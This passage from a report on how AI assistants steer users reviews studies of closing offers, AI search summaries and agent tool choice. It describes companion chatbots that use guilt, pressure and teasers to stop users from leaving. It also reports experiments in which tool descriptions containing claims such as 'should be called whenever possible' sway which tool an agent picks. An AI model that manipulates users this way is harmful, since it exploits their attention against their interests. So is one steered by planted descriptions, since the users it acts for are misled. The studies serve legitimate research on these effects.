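The release notes up to August 2026 don't mention closing offers again, and the evidence on newer models is thin. In *Serious Report*, a complaint on OpenAI's user forum, a high school teacher writes that many GPT-5.6 replies end with two or three suggested next steps, despite repeated custom instructions to leave them out. Even a conversation about how to stop the suggestions ended with one. Another forum member described similar trouble after ChatGPT switched them to GPT-5.5. The teacher also saw "Explore further" options under summaries of ChatGPT's memory, so some of these suggestions may come from the interface rather than the model. Two complaints can't show how common the problem is, but they suggest the March fix didn't end unwanted offers.

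*ChatGPT Can't Sell* (Tannenbaum, 2026) reports a much lower figure for an older model, GPT-5.4, from a November 2026 count. Tannenbaum searched the model's answers to 383 purchase-related prompts for phrases such as "if you'd like" and "I can help", and found them in 4.31%. This doesn't contradict the 70.6% for GPT-5.4 mini, which comes from a different model, different questions and a judge that read the whole answer. A fixed list of phrases misses offers worded differently. Tannenbaum's employer also has an interest in the topic, since the paper promotes a sales agent as an alternative to general assistants.

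### Saying goodbye to a companion app

None of this evidence measures how a teaser affects the reader. The clearest experiments come from companion apps, which offer chatbots as friends or partners. In 2025, a research team examined how six of these apps respond when a user says goodbye. The team had a language model act as the user, exchange four messages with the chatbot and then say it was leaving. They collected 200 replies from each app.

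In five of the apps, an average of 37.4% of replies used guilt, curiosity or pressure to try to keep the user from leaving. The share ranged from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The sixth app, a mental wellness app called Flourish, never used these tactics.

The team then tested the tactics on 1,161 American adults. Each chatted for 15 minutes with a companion built on GPT-4, sent a goodbye message and received one of six replies at random. After that they could press a button to end the conversation or keep talking for up to ten minutes.

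| Reply to the goodbye | Further messages sent | Further seconds spent |
|---|---|---|
| A friendly farewell | 0.23 | 16 |
| "I exist solely for you" | 0.93 | 42 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 0.98 | 43 |
| A demand for an answer | 1.46 | 55 |
| Grabbing the user's arm (in words) | 1.59 | 63 |
| Wanting to say "one more thing" | 3.60 | 98 |

All five tactics kept people longer than the friendly farewell, and the teaser was by far the most effective. Because people were randomly assigned a reply, the friendly farewell provides a baseline that the donated ChatGPT histories lack. Compared with that baseline, the teaser caused the extra 82 seconds.

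In a second experiment with 1,160 adults, the teaser raised curiosity from about 52 to 68 on a 100-point scale after a 15-minute chat. Enjoyment stayed at about 57, so people did not stay because they were having fun. The teaser worked just as well after five minutes as after fifteen, so its effect doesn't seem to depend on attachment to the chatbot. The team also read 250 of the continued conversations from the first experiment. In three quarters of them, the user repeated that they were leaving, and many users carried on out of politeness.

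A final experiment suggests that a company has little to lose in the short run from using the teaser, the tactic that works best. In it, 1,137 people read a short exchange and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app. The chatbot that grabbed the user's arm scored 74 out of 100, compared with 46 for a neutral goodbye and 43 for the teaser, although readers found the teaser more manipulative than the neutral goodbye. Customers who get a teaser every night may be less forgiving than people who read one exchange.

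The participants were paid and said goodbye on the software's instructions. Someone who had to catch a train would probably be harder to keep in the conversation. The participants had also already said goodbye, unlike a user who has just asked about haircuts. The March teasers relied on the same curiosity, so they may well have prolonged conversations too, but these experiments don't measure by how much.

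### Follow-ups that help

Some conversations ought to be longer. People who ask about a symptom often don't know which details matter, and a doctor would ask about those before giving an opinion. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (Sayres, Hao and colleagues, 2025) describes the Wayfinding AI, an assistant Google built to do the same.

In a first round of interviews, eight of ten participants preferred a version that asked questions for at least four turns before answering over one that answered immediately. In the second round, the assistant gave an answer and asked its questions in the same message, and only one participant answered them directly. People overlooked the questions in the long replies or thought they were rhetorical. A closing question therefore doesn't automatically keep people in a conversation. In response to these results, Google put the questions in one column and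 the best answer so far in another, so that users could see both.

The main test compared the Wayfinding AI with an ordinary Gemini 2.5 Flash chatbot. Each of 130 people discussed a health question of their own with both, in random order and without knowing which was which. The Wayfinding AI asked clarifying questions in 88% of its first replies, compared with 8% for the ordinary chatbot. Its conversations averaged 4.51 turns, compared with 3.69. Participants preferred it for helpfulness, for the relevance of its questions and for how well it fitted their situation. They had no clear preference on efficiency or on which they would use next time.

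The extra length came from conversations about what was causing a symptom, where it made sense. These rose from an average of 3.29 turns to 4.96 with the Wayfinding AI. Conversations about other health questions were shorter with it (3.43 turns against 4.44), though this difference could be due to chance. An assistant designed only to keep people talking would be unlikely to produce this pattern.

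Sayres and colleagues changed the layout and the model's behaviour together, so the questions may not fully explain the results. They also asked participants for their opinions of the conversations but did not check whether anyone ended up with a more accurate idea of what was wrong. Even so, the study is a good reason not to treat a longer conversation as a sign of manipulation.

A longer conversation is not a sign of success. *Modeling shopper interest broadness with entropy-driven dialogue policy* (2025) reports a live test of a shopping assistant that asked customers more about what they wanted before it recommended anything. The stated aim was to increase engagement, measured in rounds of conversation, and conversations did get longer. Purchases rose slightly, but the increase was not statistically significant. The extra questions may have led some shoppers to better choices or may only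 have taken up their time, and it is impossible to tell which from the length of the chats or the sales figures.

The value of an offer to keep talking also depends on what the user would otherwise do. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026) examines 2,550 test conversations in which a user with suicidal thoughts turned down a suggestion to seek outside help. Three chatbots kept recommending help much longer than the rest. The others offered to continue the conversation in 82.5% to 100% of their replies after a refusal. Continuing to talk could give company to a user who would otherwise be alone, or it could replace a call to someone who can help. Of the 8,818 replies that did urge outside help, only 2% included a question about what was making it hard to seek help. That question would also prolong the conversation, but it might make the user more willing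 to contact someone outside it.

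## Links, and whether users leave at all

An assistant can keep people from going elsewhere without making them an offer, just by telling them enough. Suppose someone searches Google for "quietest area to stay in Lisbon". A few years ago they would have got a list of links and might have opened a travel guide. Now Google may put an AI-written summary, called an AI Overview, above the links and cite a few web pages in it. The reader can open one of those pages, scroll down to an ordinary result, click an advertisement, search again or stop.

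Stopping has to count as its own next context, like "leaves" in the Lisbon table. A reader who stops never sees the travel guide or the hotel links on it, so the guide loses a visit and the hotels may lose a booking. The reader may have lost nothing, but a browsing log, like Baidu's click log, can't show whether they left satisfied.

### What people do after a search

Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) recorded the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025 and sorted each visit to a Google results page by what the person did next.

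| Next step | Page with an AI summary | Page without one |
|---|---|---|
| Clicked an ordinary result | 8% | 15% |
| Clicked a source cited in the summary | 1% | – |
| Ended the browsing session | 26% | 16% |
| Searched again or went to a site not listed on the page | about 65% | about 69% |

The last row is what remains after the others. "Ended the session" means the person left the browser for at least five seconds.

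However, the two columns cover different kinds of searches. Google showed a summary for 53% of searches with ten or more words but only 8% of those with one or two. Someone who types "facebook" wants a website, while someone who asks how long to boil an egg wants a number and might have stopped searching wherever they found it.

Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, used the same data but controlled for the form of the query and each person's habits. For a short search that wasn't a question, the odds of clicking a result were still about half as high with an overview as without one, and the odds of ending the session were about 1.6 times as high. For questions, the odds of ending the session were only about 1.2 to 1.3 times as high, probably because people who ask a question often stop whether or not they see an overview.

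The researchers make no causal claim, because the form of a query is only a rough guide to what someone wants. They identified the overviews by rerunning the searches in April, so some people may have seen a different page from the one in the data. PPC Land quotes Google's objection that the study had "a flawed methodology and skewed queryset".

### Hiding the overviews at random

In *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, Agarwal and Sen (2026) avoided the problem of different searches by running an experiment. They recruited 1,065 Americans through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Their advance plan, *AI Summaries and Online Search Behavior* (2026), had aimed for about 1,500. The participants all used desktop computers, with Google as their main search engine and Chrome as their only browser. They kept a browser extension installed for two weeks in January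 and February 2026.

The software randomly assigned participants to three groups. It left ordinary Google unchanged for 396 people. For another 374, it removed every AI Overview and moved the other results up to fill the gap. It sent the remaining 295 to AI Mode, Google's conversational search. Over 95% of the people in the two main groups noticed no change or weren't sure if there had been one.

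The extension also recorded when Google would have shown an overview that it then hid. Agarwal and Sen could therefore compare the same kind of search in both groups. These are the figures from their June 2026 revision, as PPC Land reports them:

| Searches for which Google produced an overview | Overview shown | Overview hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Organic clicks per search | 0.37 | 0.62 |
| Searches without an organic click | 73% | 54% |

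An organic click is a click on a link to another website that nobody paid Google to show. The overviews reduced organic clicks by 39.8% and raised the share of searches without an organic click by 34.5%, according to the revised abstract of Agarwal (2026), *The Impact of Google AI Overviews on Publisher Traffic and User Experience*. The two groups behaved similarly on searches that produced no overview, as expected if the extension changed nothing else.

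Earlier reports say 38% because they rely on the first draft, from April. That draft had 0.38 clicks per search with overviews and 0.61 without, and each figure differs from the later one by only one click per hundred searches. The draft covered 70,132 searches, and the revision covers 68,089. PPC Land describes the revision in detail but gives no reason for the change.

Neither percentage applies to all Google searches, because only about four in ten produced an overview. Across all searches, the April draft reports 0.64 organic clicks per search without overviews and 0.52 with them, a drop of about 19%.

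### Where the missing visitors went

After a search without an organic click, users may stop, click an ad, open Google's image results, search again or type in a web address. The experiment found no measurable rise in clicks on ads or on Google's own pages, so most of the lost visitors probably stopped, but Agarwal and Sen don't report this directly.

The experiment could not rule out a noticeable effect of overviews on how often people search again. In the April draft, people with hidden overviews made about 5 fewer searches over the two weeks than the ordinary group, which averaged 98. The margin of error on that difference runs from about 22 fewer searches to 12 more.

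An overview can reduce clicks by answering the question and by pushing the links down the page. The extension hid the whole overview, so the experiment measures the combined effect. When the overview was at the top, hiding it raised clicks by 88%, and the first ordinary result gained the most. When Google had placed the overview lower down, hiding it made no difference. This suggests that position matters a great deal, but Google chose the positions, and it may put overviews lower for searches where they are less useful. An experimenter could separate the two effects by showing the same overview at the top for some people and below the links for others.

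People may also get used to overviews and learn to scroll past them. Sen told Seufert in *Quantifying the impact of AI Overviews on outbound clicks* that the team swapped the two main groups after the first two weeks and got consistent results. A brief reaction to the change is therefore less likely to explain the results, though they can't show what happens over several years.

### Ad clicks and satisfaction

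People clicked about two sponsored links per hundred searches whether or not they saw an overview. Google earns money from these clicks but not from clicks on ordinary results, where the measured loss occurred. That loss fell on websites that receive visitors from Google for free, and some of them may now buy ads to win those visitors back.

The result does not show that Google intended this, because a company that only wanted to answer questions quickly could have produced the same figures. Someone who clicks an ad often wants to buy something, and a summary of facts is a poor substitute for a shop. The revision gives this explanation some support, since the loss of clicks was clear only for searches for information, which made up 71% of the total. For searches aimed at a purchase or a particular website, the effect was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

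Ad clicks are also so rare that the experiment could easily have missed a change. A fall of a fifth would mean only four fewer clicks per thousand searches, and Agarwal and Sen acknowledge that they might need more data to detect small effects. By contrast, PPC Land cites a finding by the marketing agency Seer Interactive that click-through rates on ads fell by 68% between June 2024 and September 2025 for searches with overviews. But this compares rates over time, so the fall also reflects everything else that changed in those fifteen months.

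In *No Cure Without Evidence?*, Radsch (2026) presents the experiment as evidence for competition regulators in the EU, Britain, Brazil and India, but Agarwal and Sen themselves write that it does not establish an antitrust violation.

Hiding the overviews made no measurable difference to how people rated Google at the end of the study. Satisfaction averaged about 4 out of 5 in both groups, and the ratings for information quality and ease of finding things were just as close. Agarwal told Seufert that people might not remember a small gain in convenience two weeks later. The survey is therefore good evidence against a large benefit, but an overview could still save someone half a minute without affecting the ratings.

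Google has said that overviews lead to "higher-quality clicks", and the experiment offers a partial test of this claim. When the extension hid the overviews, about 25 of every 62 clicks were extra ones that the overviews would have prevented. People with and without overviews were about equally likely to go back to the results or leave within ten seconds, and they spent similar amounts of time on the pages they opened. This suggests that most of the extra clicks weren't worthless. The researchers couldn't see purchases, so the extra visits may still have been worth less to a shop.

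### When a conversation replaces the list

AI Mode reduces clicks on links further. People in the AI Mode group made 0.36 organic clicks per search, compared with 0.53 for ordinary Google across all searches. The AI Mode figure counts an entire conversation as one search, so it would be lower if each question were counted separately.

This comparison is weaker evidence than the one between the two main groups, because many people in the AI Mode group uninstalled the extension or found ways around it. Those who stayed may differ from those who left, so the gap in clicks is not a clean estimate of AI Mode's effect. Those who stayed still rated their satisfaction 1.14 points lower than the ordinary group did. The real difference was probably larger, since the people who disliked AI Mode most had the most reason to leave. Being forced to use AI Mode for every search is also different from choosing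 it for a question that suits it.

### Do cited links make up for the loss?

Overviews contain links that could send readers to sites they would otherwise have missed. In Agarwal and Sen's data, these links received about 8% of all clicks. Sen told Seufert that this was higher than Pew's figure, but Pew's 1% is a share of page visits, not clicks. About 9% of Pew's visits to pages with a summary led to a click on any listed link, so the cited sources received roughly one click in nine, which is closer to Agarwal and Sen's 8%.

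An average can hide sites that depend on these links. In *Google's AI Features Sent One Site An Estimated 21% Of Its Clicks*, Southern (2026) describes a website that opted out of Google's AI features to see what it would lose. Some of the lost clicks may have come back through its ordinary listings, so its net loss could be smaller than the estimated 21%.

Google began showing website owners their clicks from AI features in December 2026. It says half the sites that appear in those features every day have a higher click-through rate there than in search overall. Wilson-Beales (2026), in *Google has revealed its AI click data. Here’s what I found*, didn't find this for most of the sites he checked, and points out that the reports can't show how much traffic AI has displaced. To measure that, a site would also need to know how many visitors it would have had without the AI overview.

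### Wikipedia before and after

Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*, estimated that missing number for Wikipedia. Google made overviews standard in the United States in May 2024 but began introducing them in the EU only in early 2025. About 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States, while German Wikipedia's readers are mostly in Germany. The researchers therefore compared 499,927 articles that exist in both languages:

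| Average monthly visits from search engines, per article | December 2023 to April 2024 | May to December 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4,222 | 3,559 | −15.7% |
| German | 624 | 557 | −10.8% |

If visits to the English articles had fallen only as fast as visits to the German ones, the average would have been 3,764. The actual average is 5.45% lower, which is the estimated effect. A similar comparison with the French articles gives an estimate of 4.82%. Together, the two estimates imply about 100 million fewer visits a month.

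This method, known as difference-in-differences, assumes that English and German traffic would have changed by the same percentage without overviews. This can't be observed directly, but traffic in the two languages moved closely together before May, which supports the assumption. The result is still moderately sensitive to it. The German comparison rules out a zero effect if later departures from the common trend were up to 40% as large as the biggest one before May, but it may not if they were larger. The release of GPT-4o, also in May, could have caused such a departure, since it may have affected English and German readers differently.

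The estimate is much smaller than Agarwal and Sen's 39.8%, but it averages over all search visits to English Wikipedia, including those from countries without overviews and from searches that produced none. If the whole decline came from American readers, it would be about 14% of their search visits (5.45 ÷ 0.40), much closer to the 19% drop across all searches in the experiment. The calculation is rough because overviews reached other countries during 2024 and Wikipedia is one of the sources they cite most.

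*What Wikipedia Reveals About AI Overviews And Web Traffic* (Southern, 2026) reports that Google disputes the use of search referrals as a measure. Referrals are incomplete because they count only the first article someone opens from a search engine and miss any others the reader would have gone on to read. They also don't measure whether readers got a good answer from the overview.

### Where ChatGPT sends people

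*AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (Shi, Gu and Zhu, 2026) examined the browsing records of American households from October 2024 to July 2025. Users followed a link to an outside website in 5.4% of ChatGPT sessions, compared with 31.1% of Google searches. The gap remained within households that used both services.

A ChatGPT session isn't the same as a Google search, though. It can contain many questions, and plenty of sessions are for tasks that don't need a link, such as drafting an email or fixing code. Some visits that came from ChatGPT may also not have been attributed to it. The study measures how often each service sends visitors to websites, but doesn't show that ChatGPT stopped people from clicking.

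The visitors ChatGPT does send go to different kinds of sites than Google's do. Reference sites' share of referrals was 13.1 percentage points larger from ChatGPT than from Google, and online tools' share was 8.8 points larger. Social media's share was 15.7 points smaller, and ad-funded sites' share was 27.5 points smaller. One explanation is that people still need to visit a site to use a tool or check a source, but not to read a short explanation. The households may also have asked ChatGPT about different things than they searched for on Google.

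In these records, Google sent about 187 times as many visits as ChatGPT, so a site could double its share of ChatGPT's referrals with little effect on its total traffic. OpenAI said in November 2026 that ChatGPT's search volume had reached a fifth of Google's, so the ratio has probably fallen since these records were made.

ChatGPT can also affect websites by replacing Google searches. When OpenAI opened ChatGPT's web search to people without an account in February 2025, people who already used ChatGPT without an account began using it more. Their ordinary searches showed no detectable overall change compared with those of Google's Gemini users, but fell by about 36% among households that had previously searched relatively little. Because OpenAI, not its users, chose the date, this is better causal evidence than comparing people who took up ChatGPT with people who didn't. It still assumes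 that Gemini users are a fair guide to what the ChatGPT users would otherwise have done.

In *Beyond Search* (Gholami, Firullo and colleagues, 2026), 308 participants visited an outside website within five minutes of 70% of their questions to chatbots, compared with 60% to 64% of their searches. The study counted any visit, including one to a page the person already planned to visit. Someone who asks ChatGPT about Lisbon hotels and then types in a hotel's address has left the chat without using a link. The 70% is therefore compatible with the low referral figures, because people can keep browsing after a chat without the chatbot having sent them to the sites they visit.

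### Links meant to protect users

Some links are meant to get the user to leave the conversation. An assistant may give a crisis line number to a user who shows signs of suicidal intent, or link to the official election website when asked about voting. Even a good answer from the assistant can't replace a trained counsellor or register anyone to vote.

Many people could need the first kind of link. Michigan Public's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) cites OpenAI's estimate that 0.15% of users show explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent in a given week. With 900 million weekly users, that is about 1.35 million people.

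A study described by Scienceline (2026) scored 29 chatbots on how they responded to suicidal messages, including whether they suggested a crisis hotline, and found that those built for mental health support fell short. Becker's Behavioral Health's *ChatGPT Health missed suicide-crisis alerts in high-risk cases* reports that OpenAI's health assistant, which is supposed to direct people at high risk to 988, the American crisis line, did not always do so in a test.

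Both studies used test cases, so they can't show what a person in danger would do after seeing the number. The effect of links to voting information is also unmeasured here. Counting how often an assistant displays an official election page doesn't show how many people registered or found their polling station because of it.

Clicks would be a poor measure of how many people call a crisis line. Someone may read the number on a laptop and dial it on their phone, which a click log would record as stopping. Withholding the number from people at random would be unethical, but researchers could give everyone the number and vary how it appears. For example, they could show it as plain text or as a button that starts the call, and compare how many people reach a counsellor. This would show which version works better, but not how many people would have called without being shown the number.

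## Which tool or service an agent picks

Users decide whether to open a link, but an agent can use a service without asking them first. If a user asks an agent to book a quiet room in Lisbon for under €120, it may choose a booking service, search it and return three hotels. The user then picks from hotels listed on a service the agent chose.

### From request to answer

The services and programs an agent can call are its tools. Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *BiasBusters*, describe the usual sequence, which for a hotel request might go like this:

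1. The agent works out what the request involves, such as a hotel search and a payment.
2. It reads the names and descriptions of the available tools. If there are thousands, a search step first shortlists the ones that best match the request, because a model can only take in so much text at once.
3. It picks a tool.
4. It fills in the tool's settings, for example the dates, a price limit and a filter for guest ratings.
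5. The tool runs and returns its results, perhaps forty hotels.
6. The agent calls another tool or writes its answer, which may mention only three of the forty.

The model has little information in step 3. *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs* (Faghih, Wang and colleagues, 2025) points out that the common standards for connecting tools show the model only a tool's name, its description and the inputs it accepts. Whoever writes the description can put anything in it, and the model can't check whether the service is fast, cheap or honest.

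According to OpenAI's *User Interaction*, a guide for app developers, ChatGPT also considers the conversation so far, any brand that the user names or that search results cite, the app's descriptions, and whether the user has already connected the app. If no connected app is an obvious match, ChatGPT uses its built-in features. An app the user has already connected therefore has an advantage over an equally good one they have never heard of.

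### The tool-choice formula

Qiu and Mei extend their basic sum over next contexts to agents like this:

P(x|u,c) = Σ Σ P(x|X_t,u,c) P(X_t|c,t) P(t|c,Tools,s)

As before, x is the promoted outcome, u the user and c the current context. The other symbols are:

- t is the tool the agent picks, and Tools is the set it can pick from.
- s is the scoring rule from the formula for retrieved documents, which can likewise favour some tools over others.
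- X_t is the information or set of options that the agent provides after using tool t, such as a shortlist of three hotels.

The two sums are over the tools and the sets of options each tool could lead to. Read from right to left, the three factors follow the order of events. The agent picks a tool, the tool leads to a set of options, and those options may lead to the outcome.

Suppose a hotel appears only on booking service A. When the agent calls A, it shortlists the hotel half the time, and the user books it in half of those cases, so the chance of a booking is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. When the agent calls service B instead, the chance is 0. An equally attractive hotel appears only on B. Now something raises the chance that the agent picks A from 0.5 to 0.9:

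| | Agent picks A half the time | Agent picks A 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Hotel on A only | 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125 | 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.225 |
| Hotel on B only | 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125 | 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.025 |
| Either hotel | 0.250 | 0.250 |

The hotel on B has lost four fifths of its bookings. The total number of bookings hasn't changed, so anyone who counts only completed bookings would miss the loss.

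The hotel on B can do very little about this, because its chance of being booked is multiplied by the chance that the agent picks B. If the hotel became twice as attractive, that chance would rise from 0.025 to 0.05, compared with a rise from 0.125 to 0.25 if the agent split evenly between A and B. Even if every user who saw B's results booked the hotel, its chance would be only 0.1. The hotel could protect itself by also listing on A, which would make its chance 0.25 whichever service the agent called, though B would still lose most of its traffic.

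Qiu and Mei call this a cascade, and it gets stronger when one tool's output becomes another's input. If the agent first picks a flight service whose cheapest flight lands at midnight, the hotel search that follows may include only places with a late check-in. That would exclude a small guesthouse that closes its desk at ten.

The formula assumes that the agent picks a single tool, so an agent that searches both services and merges the results needs a third entry in the set, "A and B". The last factor also leaves out u, so the apps a user has connected in ChatGPT, which affect the choice, have to count as part of the context.

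### Uneven choices among equivalent tools

The example starts from an even split between A and B, but language models rarely choose that evenly. Blankenstein and colleagues built ten groups of five tools that do the same job, such as forecasting the weather or identifying a language, and generated 100 requests per group that any of the five could handle. They gave each request to a model five times, rotating the list so that every tool came first once.

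To measure imbalance, they compare each tool's share of the picks with an even share:

δ = ½ Σ |Pᵢ − 1/K|

Pᵢ is the share of picks that go to tool i, and K is the number of tools. If one tool gets 60% and the other four get 10% each, δ is ½ × (0.4 + 4 × 0.1) = 0.4, which means that 40% of the picks would have to go elsewhere to make the shares even. With five tools, δ can range from 0 to 0.8. They calculate it once for the tools and once for the positions in the list, then average the two. These are four of the seven models they tested:

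| Model | Imbalance between tools | Imbalance between positions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 235B | 0.330 | 0.168 | 0.249 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.370 | 0.325 | 0.347 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.331 | 0.423 | 0.377 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 0.249 | 0.504 | 0.377 |

The averages understate the bias. A model that always picked the same tool would score 0.8 for tools and 0 for positions, and a model that always picked the first tool listed would score the reverse. Both would average 0.4, barely above GPT-4.1 mini and DeepSeek. The separate scores are more useful because the two biases need different remedies. Shuffling the list spreads the advantage of coming first across the tools, but it doesn't reduce a preference for a particular tool.

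Among tools that convert addresses into map coordinates, agents picked some up to ten times as often as others. Most of the newer models favoured the same tools, so a service that one assistant rarely picked might not get more use from another.

The best predictor of a tool's popularity was how closely its description matched the wording of the request, but the seven features the researchers examined together explained less than 40% of the variation in any model. Swapping the descriptions of the most and least popular tools reversed their popularity with Gemini in one group but made little difference in another.

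Exposure to a tool during training also affects how often a model picks it. Further training on about 3.5 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of text about one language-identification tool raised that tool's share of a small Qwen model's picks from 0.6% to 12.8%, still below the 20% that an even split would give it. A company that published huge numbers of web articles about its own tool might get some of the same benefit, but those articles would be a far smaller part of what a model learns from.

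These preferences arose without a sponsor. Even if an assistant's maker never sold placements, the hotel on B could lose out because of how B's description was worded.

**Even sampling.** Blankenstein and colleagues propose a remedy that takes the final choice away from the model. A smaller model lists the tools that can do the job, and the software picks one at random. On 1,000 test requests with eight tools each, over 99% of the tools the smaller model listed were suitable, but it missed about 11% of the suitable ones. The method reduced the average imbalance for GPT-4.1 mini from 0.380 to 0.094.

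Sampling tools evenly is fairer to the companies behind them, but it is less clear whether it is better for users. The researchers grouped tools by what they do, so a slow or inaccurate tool gets the same share as a good one. Booking services also aren't interchangeable if they list different hotels. Sampling them evenly would return both hotels in the example to 0.125, but each user would still see only one service's hotels. Searching both services would help that user more, but would take an extra call.

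Sampling tools evenly would also be easy to game. If service A registered nine nearly identical tools and B registered one, A would get 90% of the picks again. To prevent this, the software would have to know which company is behind each tool and sample by company instead.

### Rewriting a tool's description

Faghih and colleagues tested how far a developer can influence an agent's choice of tool by changing only the tool's description. They took test requests that came with one suitable tool, added a copy that did the same thing, and edited the copy's description. They ran each request twice so that each version came first once.

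When the two tools had identical descriptions, GPT-4.1 correctly used the first in 80.2% of cases and the second in 13.6%. It correctly used at least one in 81.0%, so it correctly used only the second in 0.8%. A small Qwen model never correctly used the second tool.

The edits had large effects on GPT-4.1. The first row of this table averages the two positions, since each tool would come first in half of the cases.

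| Addition to the description | Edited tool used | Unedited tool used | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9% | 46.9% | 1.0 |
| It is "actively maintained" | 79.7% | 18.6% | 4.3 |
| It is the most effective and "should be called whenever possible" | 78.3% | 10.5% | 7.5 |
| Several additions combined | 75.6% | 6.2% | 12.2 |

In the headline result, an edited tool can get over ten times as much use as the original. This ratio compares the edited tool with its rival, not with its own earlier use. The combined edit raised the tool's use from about 47% to 76%, a factor of 1.6, and most of the twelvefold ratio comes from the fall in its rival's use. The two hotels follow the same pattern, with one gaining 0.1 and the other losing 0.1 to reach a ratio of nine to one.

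With the "whenever possible" sentence, 88% of GPT-4.1's correct tool uses went to the edited tool, so a jump from 0.5 to 0.9 is realistic, at least for this model and two identical tools. GPT-4.1 handled nearly as many requests correctly as before, so users would have had no reason to notice.

Other models reacted differently. GPT-4.1 used a tool up to 44% more than its rival when told that a well-known company had developed it, but this made almost no difference to the small Qwen model. OpenAI's o4-mini was the most easily swayed by confident claims, even though it reasons at length before it answers. It correctly used the tool with the "whenever possible" sentence in 87.2% of cases and the plain one in none.

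OpenAI's *Optimize Metadata* advises developers to "Treat metadata like product copy" and to revise a description if ChatGPT picks the wrong tool. But OpenAI's *App submission guidelines* have a "Fair play" rule against descriptions that manipulate the model. An earlier, more specific version barred descriptions from trying to get the model to select an app over its competitors, and told developers to avoid words such as "best" and "official".

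The phrase "Should be called whenever possible" would clearly break that rule, but other cases are harder to judge. "This function is actively maintained" can be a statement of fact, yet a tool described this way was still used four times as often as its rival. Developers are usually advised to include an example of how to use the tool, and doing so gave a 60% advantage with the small Qwen model. A reviewer who removed every phrase that influences the model would also remove most of the useful ones.

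Faghih and colleagues doubt that making models less sensitive to wording will solve the problem, because the description remains the only evidence a model has about a tool. They suggest giving agents trustworthy records of how each tool has performed.

### Choosing among the results

Once a tool returns its results, the agent has to choose again. Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) studied this second choice in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* They built a mock online shop that showed eight products in two rows of four, and Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each had to buy one. For each of eight product types, from toothpaste to washing machines, they generated 500 versions of the page, randomising positions and tags and altering prices, ratings and review counts.

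All three agents preferred the top row, but their column preferences differed. GPT-4.1 strongly favoured the first column, Claude the middle two, and Gemini the two on the right. Claude was about five times as likely to buy a product in the middle of the top row as the same product in the bottom right corner. For Claude and GPT-4.1, moving a product up a row offset roughly a doubling of its price.

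The tags also mattered. This table shows how the chance of selection changes for a product that an agent would otherwise pick 10% of the time. The researchers tested both pictures of a web page and a plain list of product data, which is closer to what an agent gets when it calls a tool directly.

| Agent | Display | With a "Sponsored" tag | With an "Overall Pick" tag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Web page | 8.9% | 24.3% |
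| Claude Sonnet 4 | Data list | 5.4% | 58.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | Web page | 8.0% | 19.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | Data list | 1.8% | 55.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Web page | 7.9% | 42.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Data list | 8.9% | 72.7% |

Advertising can still make an agent more likely to pick a product, despite the penalty for the "Sponsored" tag. The study measured that penalty between products in the same position, but advertisers normally pay for a better one. By the study's estimates for GPT-4.1 on the web page, a product with a 10% chance of being picked in the bottom row would have about a 20% chance if it moved to the top row and carried the tag.

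The boost a product gets from the "Overall Pick" tag may be more important for redirection, since the shop decides which products get the tag. The shop could give it to its own brand, and an agent that trusts the tag would then favour that brand when choosing for the user. The agents in this test could not check whether a product deserved the tag, which the researchers had assigned at random.

Telling the agents to ignore position didn't remove their bias. Also telling them that the user was price-sensitive had more effect. The advantage of an "Overall Pick" tag almost disappeared for Claude and GPT-4.1 and shrank considerably for Gemini. This sort of influence seems to weaken when users say what they care about, although the top row kept some of its advantage with Claude and GPT-4.1.

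Rewriting product descriptions helped sellers much less than rewriting tool descriptions helped developers. In each test, a second AI model revised one product's description, and that product's share of purchases rose by an average of 2.7 to 5.6 percentage points, depending on the agent. Three quarters of the revisions had no statistically significant effect. Product descriptions probably mattered less because agents could also compare prices, ratings and reviews, while the paired tools in the other experiment differed only in their descriptions.

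These preferences can also change suddenly when a model is updated. During the study, Google replaced a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release. The agent went from slightly preferring the bottom row to preferring the top one, and its favourite toilet paper changed from Cottonelle to Angel Soft. The models in all three studies date from 2025 or earlier, so the exact figures are a poor guide to which shop or brand a current agent would favour.

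### ChatGPT's app suggestions

Users normally can't see an agent pick a tool, but in December 2025 ChatGPT showed some of them a choice it had made. OpenAI's *Introducing apps in ChatGPT* (2025) had said that ChatGPT would suggest apps "at the right time". The prompts to connect Peloton's app, described earlier, appeared in conversations unrelated to fitness. Weatherbed, writing for The Verge, reports that users also complained about prompts for the retailer Target. According to TechSpot (2025), some people kept getting suggestions for Spotify that conflicted with subscriptions they already had. The suggestions could appear on both free and paid plans, except in the EU, Switzerland and the UK.

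OpenAI said that no company had paid for the suggestions. On 5 December its chief research officer, Mark Chen, wrote that the company had switched off this kind of suggestion while it worked on "the model's precision", and that it was looking at ways to let users reduce or turn off suggestions. A day later Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, wrote that any screenshots circulating were "either not real or not ads". TechRadar quotes a user who replied that even the real ones were eroding trust because they felt like ads.

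These weren't ads in the usual sense, because nobody paid for them, but an unpaid suggestion can redirect people just as well. Someone who subscribed to a competitor but pressed the Spotify button would have ended up in a different app from their usual one. The Peloton prompt probably redirected hardly anyone, because few people discussing Elon Musk want an exercise class. Neither TechSpot nor TechRadar reports how many users connected an app.

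The episode is better evidence about the quality of ChatGPT's choices. It picked apps that plainly didn't suit the conversation, and people could tell because the choice appeared on screen as a button they could ignore. An equally poor choice between two booking services would be much harder to spot, since both would return plausible hotels.

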